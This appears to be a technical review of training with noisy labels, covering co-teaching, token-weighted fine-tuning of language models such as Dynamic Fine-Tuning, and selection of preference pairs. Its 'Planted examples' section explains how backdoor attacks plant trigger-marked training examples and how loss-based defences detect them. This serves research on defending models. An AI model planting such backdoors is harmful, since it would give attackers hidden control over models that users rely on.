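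People can also choose an unrepresentative trusted set on purpose. *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples* (2024) cites evidence that a classifier performs better after a change of setting if the validation set contains data from the new setting. So if a model will mostly be used on photos of beaches, its trusted set should probably contain some. The paper's own method selects the hardest training examples for the validation set. This directs training towards the student's weaknesses when the labels are clean, but when they are noisy, many of the hardest examples will be mislabelled, and the method could favour training examples with the same errors.

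The same paper says that needing a clean validation set limits the use of these methods, and mentions generating "pseudo-clean" data as a substitute. This saves labelling, but the feedback loop returns if the student's own predictions decide which examples count as clean.

### Co-teaching

Another way to weaken the loop is to stop a network from choosing its own training examples. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks with the same design but different random starting points. In each mini-batch, each network picks its lowest-loss examples, and the other network trains on them. Over the first ten passes through the data, the share of examples they drop rises from zero to the noise rate.

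Suppose an image of a hen is labelled "horse". Network A has learned this wrong label and gives it a probability of 0.7, while network B gives it 0.05. If A trained on the examples it selected itself, it would keep this one and train on it again. In Co-teaching, A passes the example to B instead. B takes a step towards the wrong label but still has a high loss on the example, so B doesn't pass it back, and A stops training on it.

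Han and colleagues compared this with the self-paced version of MentorNet, in which a single network's losses determine which examples it trains on. Neither method had clean labels. In the rows marked "one class", 45% of the labels in each class are changed to one other class. The figures are test accuracies in percent, averaged over the last ten passes through the training data.

| Data and noise | Ordinary | Self-paced MentorNet | Co-teaching |
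|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 50% uniform | 66.1 | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| MNIST, 45% to one class | 56.5 | 80.9 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% uniform | 48.9 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 45% to one class | 49.5 | 58.1 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% uniform | 25.2 | 39.0 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 45% to one class | 32.0 | 31.6 | 34.8 |

Co-teaching did better in every row. Under uniform noise, the difference was one to three points. Under the harder noise, it was nearly 15 points on CIFAR-10 but only about three on CIFAR-100. On MNIST with uniform noise, the two methods chose equally clean examples, so better selection can't explain Co-teaching's small advantage there. Under the harder noise, Co-teaching chose cleaner examples. The comparison doesn't include MentorNet DD, which learns from true labels.

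Han and colleagues gave Co-teaching the true noise rate, which nobody knows precisely for real data. The results depend heavily on how many examples the method drops. On MNIST with 45% of labels moved to one class, accuracy was 87.6% when the networks dropped exactly 45% of the examples. It was 66.7% when they dropped half as many, 97.9% when they dropped 1.25 times as many and 69.5% when they dropped 1.5 times as many.

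The exchange removes mistakes that only one network makes. If each network wrongly keeps 10% of the wrong labels and their mistakes are independent, both keep only 1%. But both networks train on the same data, and giving them different starting points doesn't correct an error that comes from the labels. When 60% of long-eared horses are labelled "donkey", both networks move towards predicting "donkey" and have higher losses on the correct labels. Neither passes the correct labels to the other, so the error remains, as it would with one network.

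In the medical benchmark, the exchange worked on tissue images with 50% instance-dependent noise. Co-teaching chose mostly correct labels and averaged 86.5% over the last five passes, compared with 56.5% for ordinary training. The exchange failed on the same images with 90% noise, because the networks fitted the wrong labels so quickly that those labels had low losses too. Co-teaching then averaged 15.5% and ordinary training 15.1%. When only a tenth of the labels are right, no method could be expected to identify the correct ones from the labels alone.

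The two networks can also become more alike as they train. A variant called Co-teaching+ tries to prevent this by training only on examples where the networks' predictions differ. On the same tissue images with 20% noise, it averaged 92.3% and Co-teaching averaged 90.5%, but with 50% noise Co-teaching+ averaged only 66.1%. Han and colleagues had already criticised an older method for relying on disagreement, because the examples two networks disagree on include many wrong labels.

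### Planted examples

Errors in the training data can also be deliberate. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds training examples that share a distinctive mark and gives them all the same label. The trained model behaves normally unless an input contains the mark, in which case it gives the attacker's label.

Planted examples are often easy to learn. The mark is simple, it always comes with the same label, and every planted example pulls the model in the same direction. The probability the model assigns to their labels therefore rises quickly, and a rule that favours low losses gives them full weight. This increases their influence only slightly. If 10 planted photographs have a weight of 0.99, 890 typical ones have 0.95 and 100 hard ones have 0.1, the planted photographs' share of the total weight rises from 1.0% to 1.1%. The larger danger is that people may rely on such a rule to protect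 against bad data, when it gives no protection against planted examples.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) found that image classifiers learned backdoor examples much faster than clean ones, and learned the strongest attacks fastest. Its defence reverses the small-loss rule by treating the examples with the lowest losses as suspect. It sets aside a small share of these early in training and later trains the model to unlearn them.

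Low loss early in training therefore suggests a correct label when the errors are accidental, but it can suggest an attack when someone has planted a mark in the data. Most low-loss examples are not part of an attack, so discarding them all would remove the best-labelled part of the data. The 2021 result also implies that weaker attacks are harder to find by looking for early low loss, because a model learns them more slowly.

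Khaddaj and colleagues later argued in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that, without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a planted feature from one that occurs naturally. Their own detection method assumes that the planted feature is the strongest in the data. If they are right that such assumptions are needed, a weighting rule based on loss cannot tell the two apart by itself, and it helps to know where the examples came from.

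### Ways to limit the loop

The simplest precaution is a burn-in period before the learned weights apply, as in MentorNet. LiLAW's burn-in lasts for one pass. Burn-in protects against a bad start. In the calculation with the weight $p^2$ and 40% wrong labels, a student that starts at $p = 0.7$ ends up certain of the wrong label. With a burn-in, it would first move to 0.4, and the weights would then lead it to the right label. But burn-in doesn't help when most of the labels are wrong. If 60% are wrong, it takes the student to 0.6, and the weights then make the student certain of the wrong label.

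Setting a minimum weight keeps contradicting labels in the training data. If the weight is $f + (1-f)p$, its minimum is $f$. With 60% wrong labels, the student settles at $p = 0.91$ when $f$ is 0.05 and at 0.65 when $f$ is 0.5, instead of going to 1. With 40% wrong labels, it settles at 0.09 and 0.35 for the same values of $f$, instead of going to 0. A higher minimum therefore reduces the harm in the first case and the benefit in the second by the same amount.

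In *LWCAL*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a method for calibrating a trained model that gives calibration labels weights between 0.05 and 1, with lower weights for labels the model contradicts. They used random forests on nine small tabular datasets, with noise in both the training and the calibration labels. The table gives the average loss on clean test labels (lower is better).

| Label noise | No calibration | Unweighted calibration | Weighted calibration |
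|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.298 | 0.243 | 0.223 |
| 20% | 0.381 | 0.347 | 0.279 |
| 30% | 0.479 | 0.485 | 0.432 |
| 40% | 0.594 | 0.620 | 0.700 |

Weighting improved the probabilities with up to 30% label noise but made them worse at 40%, even with the minimum weight. At that level, the model used to judge the labels had also been trained on very noisy data. A second version, which moves back towards the original probabilities when the model and the labels disagree too often, reduced the loss at 40% noise to 0.640, still worse than no calibration. Weighting also raised the average loss, from 0.428 to 0.450, when the noise mainly turned positive labels into negative ones. The researchers recommend collecting cleaner labels, modelling the errors or not relying on the probabilities when the noise is that heavy.

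Class-wise normalisation rescales the weights so that each recorded label keeps its share of the total, which prevents a mentor from down-weighting every "donkey" label at once. The medical benchmark proposes a related change, a separate selection threshold for each class. Together with label smoothing during the burn-in and an extra regularisation term, it improved results on data with real labelling errors. But neither approach protects a group within a class. For example, all of the "horse" label's share can still go to short-eared horses.

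Of these precautions, only a separately labelled trusted set adds information about which labels are right. Suppose specialists label the trusted photographs and mislabel only 10% of long-eared horses. The trusted gradient then pulls towards $p = 0.1$, and "horse" labels gain weight even though they are in the minority in the training data. This works only if the specialists don't share the original annotators' mistake and the set contains long-eared horses. When Liu, Lyu and colleagues calibrated with correct labels, the average loss over all noise levels was 0.340, compared with 0.396 for their best method without them.

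Researchers need clean test labels to tell whether these methods have worked. On a set of test photographs of long-eared horses, 60% of which are mislabeled "donkey", a model that always answers "donkey" scores 60% and a model that always answers "horse" scores 40%. With correct labels, they score 0% and 100%.

Noisy validation labels can be good enough for choosing when to stop training, as long as most of them are right. With 50% noise on the tissue images, ordinary training reached 76.6% at its best pass, and the pass with the highest accuracy on noisy validation labels scored 76.3%. With 90% noise, the best pass scored 20.8%, and the pass chosen using noisy labels scored 11.1%, lower than the average of the last five passes.

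Even with clean test labels, researchers need to report accuracy by group, because average accuracy would hardly show a failure on long-eared horses.

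## Whether fine-tuning should trust what a language model already believes

Most of the methods so far train a network from scratch, so the predicted probabilities that set the example weights come from the same doubtful labels the network is learning. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of other text before fine-tuning begins. If it assigns almost no probability to a word in a demonstration, the demonstration may well be wrong. Since 2025, researchers have used this argument to bring back weighting by predicted probability, now applied to single words and parts of words.

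A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In supervised fine-tuning, each token of a demonstrated answer is a separate training example. The text so far is the input, the next token is the label, and $p$ is the probability the model gives that token out of tens of thousands of possible ones.

A low $p$ can mean that the demonstration contains a mistake, or just that it uses "hence" where the model would have written "so", which hardly matters. It can also mean that the token carries a fact or a step of reasoning that the model lacks, and those tokens are the most worth learning.

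### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Much of the later work builds on Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proposed in *On the Generalization of SFT*. They wanted to explain why models trained on demonstrations often do worse on new problems than models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Let $y^*$ be the demonstrated answer and $\pi(y)$ the probability that the model writes the answer $y$. Wu and colleagues rewrite the step of ordinary fine-tuning as an average over answers the model writes itself:

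$$\nabla \log \pi(y^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y)} \cdot \mathbf{1}[y = y^*] \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ works as a reward because it is 1 when the model's answer matches the demonstration and 0 otherwise. With this reward, ordinary fine-tuning looks like reinforcement learning with an extra weight of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the demonstration. Wu and colleagues argue that this weight becomes far too large when $p$ is small, which makes training unstable and leads the model to overfit to unlikely demonstrations.

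Their remedy multiplies the loss by $p$ to cancel the $1/p$. The probability of a whole answer would be a useless weight, since 100 tokens at $p = 0.8$ have a joint probability of about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. They therefore weight each token separately:

$$L = -\sum_t \text{sg}(p_t) \log p_t$$

Here sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means the program treats the weight as a constant when it computes the training step. The change takes one line of code.

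The equation is correct, but it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning is flawed. The weight $1/p$ applies only when the model writes the demonstrated answer, which it does with probability $p$, so the weight and the probability cancel. In ordinary fine-tuning, the pull on a token's score is $1 - p$, which never exceeds 1. The change replaces the goal of raising the average log-probability of the demonstrated tokens with that of raising their average probability. This gives the same $p(1-p)$ pull as mean absolute error, which made learning so slow on CIFAR-100. A pretrained model can avoid this slow learning because many tokens start with a high $p$.

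Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from 2024, on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.92 to 18.01 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 31.58 with Dynamic Fine-Tuning, the weighted version. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score on the three benchmarks of competition problems, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised it on all five benchmarks. Dynamic Fine-Tuning also produced a higher average than ordinary fine-tuning with each of the other four models, though the gap was small for LLaMA-3.2-3B (4.65 against 3.24).

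Part of this gain may come from fewer random errors in sampling rather than from better mathematics. Wu and colleagues drew answers at temperature 1, so the program picked each token at random with the probability the model gave it. If a solution has 200 tokens and each has a 1% chance of being an error that ruins the solution, only 13% of solutions avoid such errors. Cutting that chance to 0.2% raises the share to 67%. Weighting by $p$ sharpens the model's predictions, so it should reduce these errors, but so would sampling at a lower temperature, which needs no training. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer sampling errors and how much from better mathematics.

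Wu and colleagues point out that their weighting is the reverse of focal loss. They argue that underfitting used to be the main worry but that overfitting and memorisation now matter more.

### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested when the reversal pays. Their study covers eight models, 27 benchmarks and seven subject areas, and uses the family of losses

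$$f(p) = \frac{1 - p^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This is generalised cross-entropy with $\alpha$ in place of $q$, except that $\alpha$ may exceed 1. Each token gets the weight $p^{\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the same steps as Dynamic Fine-Tuning. At $\alpha = 10$, a token with $p = 0.5$ has a weight of about 0.001, so nearly all the influence comes from tokens the model already predicts well.

They sorted tasks by the average probability the model gave the demonstrated tokens before fine-tuning. This average was about 0.8 in mathematics, between 0.5 and 0.6 in medicine, and close to 0.01 for most models on figfont puzzles, which use letters drawn with keyboard characters. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

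| Task and model | Average $p$ at the start | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary | Weight $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |
| Puzzles, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Weighting won clearly in mathematics, roughly tied in medicine and failed completely on the puzzles. The first two rows use the same model, so the result depends on how well a model has learned the subject, not just on how strong it is overall.

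The puzzle scores count only exact matches, and Qwen2.5-7B was the only model that learned to solve many puzzles with either loss. Weighted fine-tuning also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a more lenient measure of how closely an answer resembles the right one. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 44.9 to 10.2, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 82.5.

The size of the pulls explains much of this. Weighting removes only a fifth of a token's pull at $p = 0.8$, but 99% at $p = 0.01$. Suppose an answer has five tokens at 0.01 and one at 0.5, perhaps a space or a bracket. The token at 0.5 supplies 9% of the total pull in ordinary training and 83% with the weights, so training mostly reinforces the one token that carries no information.

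In mathematics, training on low-probability tokens hurt performance. When Li, Qiu and colleagues used the ordinary loss but dropped every token with $p$ below 0.2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.2, slightly better than with smooth weights. In a smaller model, most of the harm came from the tenth of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and training on only the tenth with the highest probabilities gave the best results. The model had almost nothing left to learn from those tokens, which suggests that fine-tuning here mainly drew out an ability it already had.

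The sampling temperature may account for some of the contrast between subjects. The researchers used temperature 1 in mathematics and temperature 0 in medicine and the puzzles. Sharper predictions help at temperature 1, whereas the model always takes the most likely token at temperature 0. This can't explain the failure on the puzzles, but it may make the advantage in mathematics look larger than it would at a lower temperature. A smaller effective learning rate seems a less likely explanation, because changing the learning rate over a wide range made little difference in their early tests.

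The advantage of weighting also grew with model size. On general instruction-following, judges preferred the weighted model's answers 41% of the time at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 58% at 14 billion. Li, Qiu and colleagues used lower learning rates for the larger models, so size wasn't the only thing that changed. In mathematics, the gap kept widening up to 32 billion parameters, the largest size they tried.

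They also ran one test with wrong labels, on science questions that the untrained models answered correctly more than 80% of the time. With clean labels, ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B reached 91.0% and weighting reached 86.2%. With wrong labels added, ordinary fine-tuning fell to 27.2% and weighting scored 85.0%. This fits the original case for favouring easy examples, since the model already knew most of the right answers. But the fall to 27.2%, which is close to guessing among four options, is strangely large for noise that the researchers describe only as small.

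### What the theorem assumes

Li, Qiu and colleagues prove that which of two losses works better depends on whether the model is weak or strong. Their theorem compares how fast each loss raises the probability of the right token at the first instant of training. It assumes that a weak model gives every token the same probability, and that a strong model gives the right token and the demonstrated token a combined probability of at least 0.55 in at least 70% of cases. It also assumes that each position has exactly one right token, and that the network is simplified so that training can move each token's score independently.

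Whether weighting helps depends on whether the demonstrated token is the right one. When it is, the ordinary loss raises its probability $p$ faster at first, by a factor of $1/p$. When the two tokens differ and together hold more than half of the probability, each step towards the demonstrated token lowers the probability of the right one, and a small weight limits the damage. A weak model gives the right token almost no probability, so a bad demonstration does little harm at first, and the ordinary loss does better because it learns faster from correct demonstrations.

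So the theorem supports weighting when demonstrations often differ from the token the model should produce. It applies only to the start of training, and it doesn't cover a strong model learning from demonstrations that correct its mistakes.

### Anchoring to the original model

Dynamic Fine-Tuning takes its loss weights from the model being trained, so it has the same feedback loop as other methods that do this. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model drifts away from its original predictions as training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data.

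To limit this drift, Zhu and colleagues add a penalty of $\lambda$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions to the current ones. If the original model gave a token the probability $p_0$, the penalty adds $\lambda(p_0 - p)$ to the update of that token's score. Suppose two continuations of a sentence were equally likely at the start and 60% of the demonstrations use the first. Weighting by $p$ alone drives the first continuation's probability to 1, as in the earlier calculation with 60% wrong labels. With the penalty at $\lambda = 0.05$, the value Zhu and colleagues used, the probability settles at 0.89.

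The experiments covered three amounts of training data and used LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model, for medicine and Qwen2.5-7B for mathematics. Before fine-tuning, the average scores were 31.4 in medicine and 12.6 in mathematics.

| Training | Medicine, 10,000 examples | Medicine, 100,000 | Mathematics, 10,000 | Mathematics, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.4 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| Ordinary with anchor | 31.0 | 31.9 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
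| Weight $p$ | 29.2 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| Weight $p$ with anchor | 42.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

With 10,000 medical examples, weighting by $p$ alone left the model worse than before fine-tuning, but adding the anchor gave the best result. The anchor did not help ordinary fine-tuning, so the gain came from combining it with the weighting.

Drift probably doesn't explain everything, though. If the model moves further from its starting point with every step, longer training should make the problem worse. Yet in medicine, weighting by $p$ overtook ordinary fine-tuning when the data grew from 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

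### Weights from a frozen model

Another way to break the loop is to compute each token's weight from a frozen copy of the model made before fine-tuning. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) does this with one extra pass over the training data and stores one number per token.

The researchers first measured how quickly the weights change under Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Early in training on 10,000 medical questions, the correlation between the current and original probabilities fell to about 0.8. They then sorted the tokens of 64 held-out answers into five groups by original probability. Probabilities in the groups that started high rose to nearly 1, while those in the lowest groups fell towards 0. Ordinary fine-tuning showed the same pattern more weakly.

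Freezing the model that weights the training examples is not enough if that model has already been trained with weights it computed itself. Wang and colleagues froze a copy of a model after Dynamic Fine-Tuning on just 2,000 examples, then used it to weight the training of a fresh model. The results were much worse than with a copy frozen before Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

The mathematics results use two measures. Average accuracy is the percentage of the 16 answers sampled for each problem that are correct, and coverage is the percentage of problems that at least one of the 16 answers solves.

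| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, coverage | Qwen3-8B-Base, average | Qwen3-8B-Base, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 64.1 | 29.9 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary | 23.5 | 55.5 | 23.2 | 55.0 |
| Weight from current model | 35.9 | 53.9 | 36.4 | 57.4 |
| Weight from frozen model | 39.7 | 68.6 | 36.7 | 63.8 |
| Frozen model, half-mass rule | 40.7 | 69.6 | 39.2 | 65.6 |

Dynamic Fine-Tuning, in the third row, raised average accuracy well above that of the untrained models but lowered coverage. The fine-tuned models solved fewer different problems but did so more reliably, as one would expect if much of the gain came from sharper predictions. Frozen weights raised average accuracy further. They also raised coverage with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and lowered it only slightly with Qwen3-8B-Base.

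The half-mass rule in the last row keeps a token if the original model gave at least half of its probability to that token and all the tokens no more likely than it. If three tokens had probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the rule would keep the second, because 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.6, and drop the third. This keeps sensible choices where many tokens are plausible. But it gives zero weight to tokens the original model ranked low, however often they occur in the data.

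The narrowing also matters for later training. Wang and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to each version of Qwen3-8B-Base. The version trained with ordinary fine-tuning reached an average accuracy of 42.7%. The Dynamic Fine-Tuning version reached only 39.6%, even though it had been well ahead before reinforcement learning. The version trained with the half-mass rule reached 47.7%.

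### Where the weights lead in the end

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked out what the two kinds of weight aim at in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*. Take one position in a text, and let $d(v)$ be the share of demonstrations that continue with token $v$. If the weights stay fixed for one round and training finds the best model for them, the new probability of $v$ is proportional to $d(v)$ times its old probability. After $k$ rounds of Dynamic Fine-Tuning,

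$$p_k(v) \propto p_0(v)\, d(v)^k$$

As the power $k$ grows, the probability of the most common token in the data goes to 1. With frozen weights, $d(v)$ is multiplied by $p_0(v)$ only once, so the target stays at $p_0(v)\,d(v)$, rescaled to add up to 1.

If 60% of demonstrations continue "the horse" with "galloped" and 40% with "ran", ordinary fine-tuning trains the model towards a 60% probability for "galloped". If the original model gave "galloped" 20% and "ran" 80%, and each example is weighted by that original probability throughout training, the target is 27%. Dynamic Fine-Tuning updates the weights as the model changes, so the probability of "galloped" is 27% after one round and 94% after ten, and it converges to 100%.

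In this calculation, Dynamic Fine-Tuning keeps none of the model's original preference, while frozen weights keep it permanently. The first result seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that tokens with a low starting probability sank towards zero. However, the proof assumes that each round reaches its optimum, that one token is strictly the most common, and that this token starts with a nonzero probability. Real training takes small steps, which weighting makes tiny when $p$ is low, and usually stops long before the limit used in the proof. Most long passages also occur only once in the data, so the shares $d(v)$ make sense only for passages the model treats alike.

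With frozen weights, the result depends heavily on the quality of the original predictions. Hu and colleagues try to improve them by showing the frozen model the correct final answer while it computes the weights. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies a token's usual weight by

$$\frac{\text{chance of the correct answer given the text including this token}}{\text{chance of the correct answer given the text before it}}$$

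A step that doubles the chance of reaching the right answer gets twice the weight. The method did better than ordinary fine-tuning and the other weighting methods in most of the paper's tests on mathematics and code. It needs a verified answer for each problem, which serves much the same purpose as a trusted set.

### Complex data and long tasks

Weighting can also limit how much a model learns from difficult data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, using synthetic arithmetic problems with difficulty set by the number of operations. Dynamic Fine-Tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning when the problems were hard and there were few examples. As the number of examples grew, Dynamic Fine-Tuning stopped improving sooner, and ordinary fine-tuning overtook it.

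In a related experiment, they removed whole examples. Dropping the 10% of mathematics problems with the longest worked solutions helped when the training set was small and hurt when it was large. Dropping the 10% with the shortest solutions helped only when the set was large. So down-weighting hard examples may help mainly when there are too few of them to learn from. But in the medical results of Zhu and colleagues, weighting improved relative to ordinary fine-tuning as the data grew, so the amount of data can't be the only factor.

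Results on longer tasks are less favourable to weighting. In *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,000 records of a software agent fixing bugs, each a long series of reasoning steps and commands. On 89 bug-fixing tasks with three attempts each, the model solved 54 before fine-tuning, 59 after ordinary fine-tuning and 40 after Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

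Li, Liang and colleagues found that the tokens with the most weight were mostly dispensable words and fixed parts of the command format. Those with the least were a mix of stylistic choices and the agent's key decisions, so the weighting suppressed both. Their own method compares how well the original model predicts a whole turn with and without a hint about the action that follows, and gives more weight to turns that the hint makes more predictable. It also solved 59 tasks, and it damaged the model's other abilities less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

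### Separating doubtful tokens from unknown ones

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) explain this weakness in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*. They show that weighting a token by $w$ is equivalent to training towards a target that puts a share $w$ on the demonstrated token and $1 - w$ on the model's current predictions. If the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of $p = 0.05$ and $w = p$, the token's target probability is only 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.10. The rest of the target repeats the model's own predictions, so it corrects nothing. This is reasonable if the token is doubtful, but not if the model lacks the knowledge that fine-tuning should supply. Xie and colleagues replace some of the model's own predictions in the target with those of a second model, which helps if the second model knows more.

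*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread of the model's predictions instead. If "essentially", "basically" and "roughly" would all fit, each has a low probability and none is an error. But if the model gives 0.95 to "6" and the demonstration has "5", the low probability of "5" reflects a real conflict between the model and the demonstration. The method compares the demonstrated token's rank with the rank expected from the spread. A demonstrated token ranked fifth gets a weight of 1 when the expected rank is also five, but about 1.46 when the expected rank is 1.1. The method therefore gives extra weight to demonstrated tokens that conflict with a confident prediction, whereas Dynamic Fine-Tuning nearly ignores them.

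The danger is that some of these disagreements are errors in the demonstrations. When Yu and colleagues inserted noise into the training text, 26% of the noise tokens were among the 10% of tokens that their method emphasised most, compared with 40% for a rule based on probability alone and 55% for one based on spread alone. A random choice would have included 10% of the noise tokens, so all three methods emphasised noise more than chance would.

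### Suppressing an update and reversing it

All the weights discussed here are zero or positive, which limits what they can do, as *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) argues. A positive weight always raises the demonstrated token's score and lowers the others, and a weight of zero leaves them unchanged. Neither can push the model away from a bad demonstration or undo what it has already learned from one. The paper limits this claim to the direct effect of training on that token. Training on other tokens may still reverse the effect, because all tokens share the same network.

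SCALE first completes ordinary fine-tuning and freezes the result. It then learns multipliers that scale the changes fine-tuning made, with values that vary by token and by part of the network. A multiplier of 1 keeps a change, 0 removes it, a negative value reverses it and a value above 1 amplifies it. On mathematics benchmarks, SCALE outscored Dynamic Fine-Tuning by 5.0 points with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 6.1 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.9 with Qwen3-4B-Base.

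SCALE sets its multipliers to make the model's predictions as certain as possible, without checking any answers. In a simple case with one right and one wrong option, Li, He and colleagues show that this strengthens helpful updates if the model already gives the higher probability to the right option, and harmful ones if it gives it to the wrong option. So although SCALE can reverse an update, which updates it reverses still depends on the model's own confidence.

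### Rare facts, minority languages and confident errors

Average scores on mathematics, medicine and code can't show whether a model learns the few tokens that carry new information. For example, if a demonstration reads "The bridge opened in 1887", a model may predict the first four words fairly well but give "1887" a probability of 0.01. Dynamic Fine-Tuning then teaches the model the form of the sentence but almost nothing about the date, which might even encourage it to write such sentences with a made-up year. The science questions that Li, Qiu and colleagues used don't test this, because the models could already answer most of them.

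Li, Qiu and colleagues tested seven languages that are scarce in pretraining data: Marathi, Telugu, Nepali, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Ordinary fine-tuning scored higher than weighted fine-tuning in every language with both models. LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 7.1% before fine-tuning, 11.5% after weighted fine-tuning and 16.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. In Telugu, weighting halved the model's score from 5.0% to 2.5%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 13.3%.

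Those runs used only data in the seven languages, so anyone who checked the average $p$ first would have known to avoid weighting. A more likely case is a small amount of Zulu in mostly English data. Suppose 95% of the tokens are English with $p = 0.8$ and 5% are Zulu with $p = 0.05$. The average is 0.76, which suggests that the model knows the data well. In ordinary training, the Zulu tokens supply 20% of the pull. Weighting by $p$ cuts this to 1.5%. None of the benchmarks described here tests such a mixture.

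Demonstrations that correct a confident error are the hardest case for weighting. Suppose a model gives a superseded drug dose with probability 0.99 and the current dose with probability 0.01, and 90% of the demonstrations use the current one. Ordinary fine-tuning initially pulls the model towards the current dose with a strength of 0.89, compared with 0.008 for Dynamic Fine-Tuning. A single pass through the data with Dynamic Fine-Tuning may therefore barely reduce the error. If the weights are frozen at their initial values, training moves the model towards a probability of only 8% for the current dose, however long it lasts.

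A direct test would fine-tune a model on data that includes the right answers to questions it previously answered wrongly with high confidence, then report accuracy on those questions separately. The data should also include some wrong demonstrations, because a method that learns every correction will learn those too.

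## Whether a model's confidence should overrule preference labels and weak supervisors

Many labels used to train language models record what people want, such as which of two answers they prefer. When the model assigns such a label a low probability, the label may reflect an annotator's mistake, a minority view, or a correction the model is meant to learn. A similar problem arises when the labels come from a supervisor less capable than the model it is training.

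### How preference pairs train a model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a response that the annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model on such pairs to give each response a score $r$. They then train the language model to write responses with high scores. The reward model's predicted probability for the recorded preference is

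$$p = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and its loss is $-\log p$.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss but defines a response's score as

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model writes response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same probability before preference training, and $\beta$ is a setting. A response's score rises as the model becomes more likely to write it than it originally was.

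In both methods, each pair pushes its two scores apart with strength $1-p$, and a pair is hard if its $p$ is low. At the start of DPO, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are equal, so every pair has $p = 0.5$, regardless of which response the model is more likely to generate. A pair becomes hard only if training on the other pairs shifts the model toward the opposite preference. Some researchers also use "hard" for near-ties, which are pairs whose two responses have almost the same quality rating.

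### Dropping the hardest pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues argue for dropping hard preference pairs in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025). To measure difficulty, they split the data in half at random, train a model on each half with DPO and record each pair's loss under the model that hasn't seen it. They do this three times and average the losses. Their method, Selective DPO, then trains only on the pairs with the lowest average loss.

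They tested it on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the easier half of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs. The table gives percentage win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark for two of the models. The adjusted figures correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, adjusted | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, adjusted |
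|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.5 | 15.1 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| DPO, suspect labels flipped | 13.1 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 19.1 |
| Selective DPO | 28.9 | 27.1 | 25.3 | 24.9 |

Training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as going from easy to hard, so the benefit came mainly from leaving the hard pairs out.

Gao and colleagues argue that hard preference pairs do harm because they exceed the model's capacity, and that most are labeled correctly. Their evidence is that the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion, and that flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help. But many of those labels could still be wrong, because flipping them all helps only if more than half are wrong. If 30% are wrong, for example, flipping them all leaves 70% wrong.

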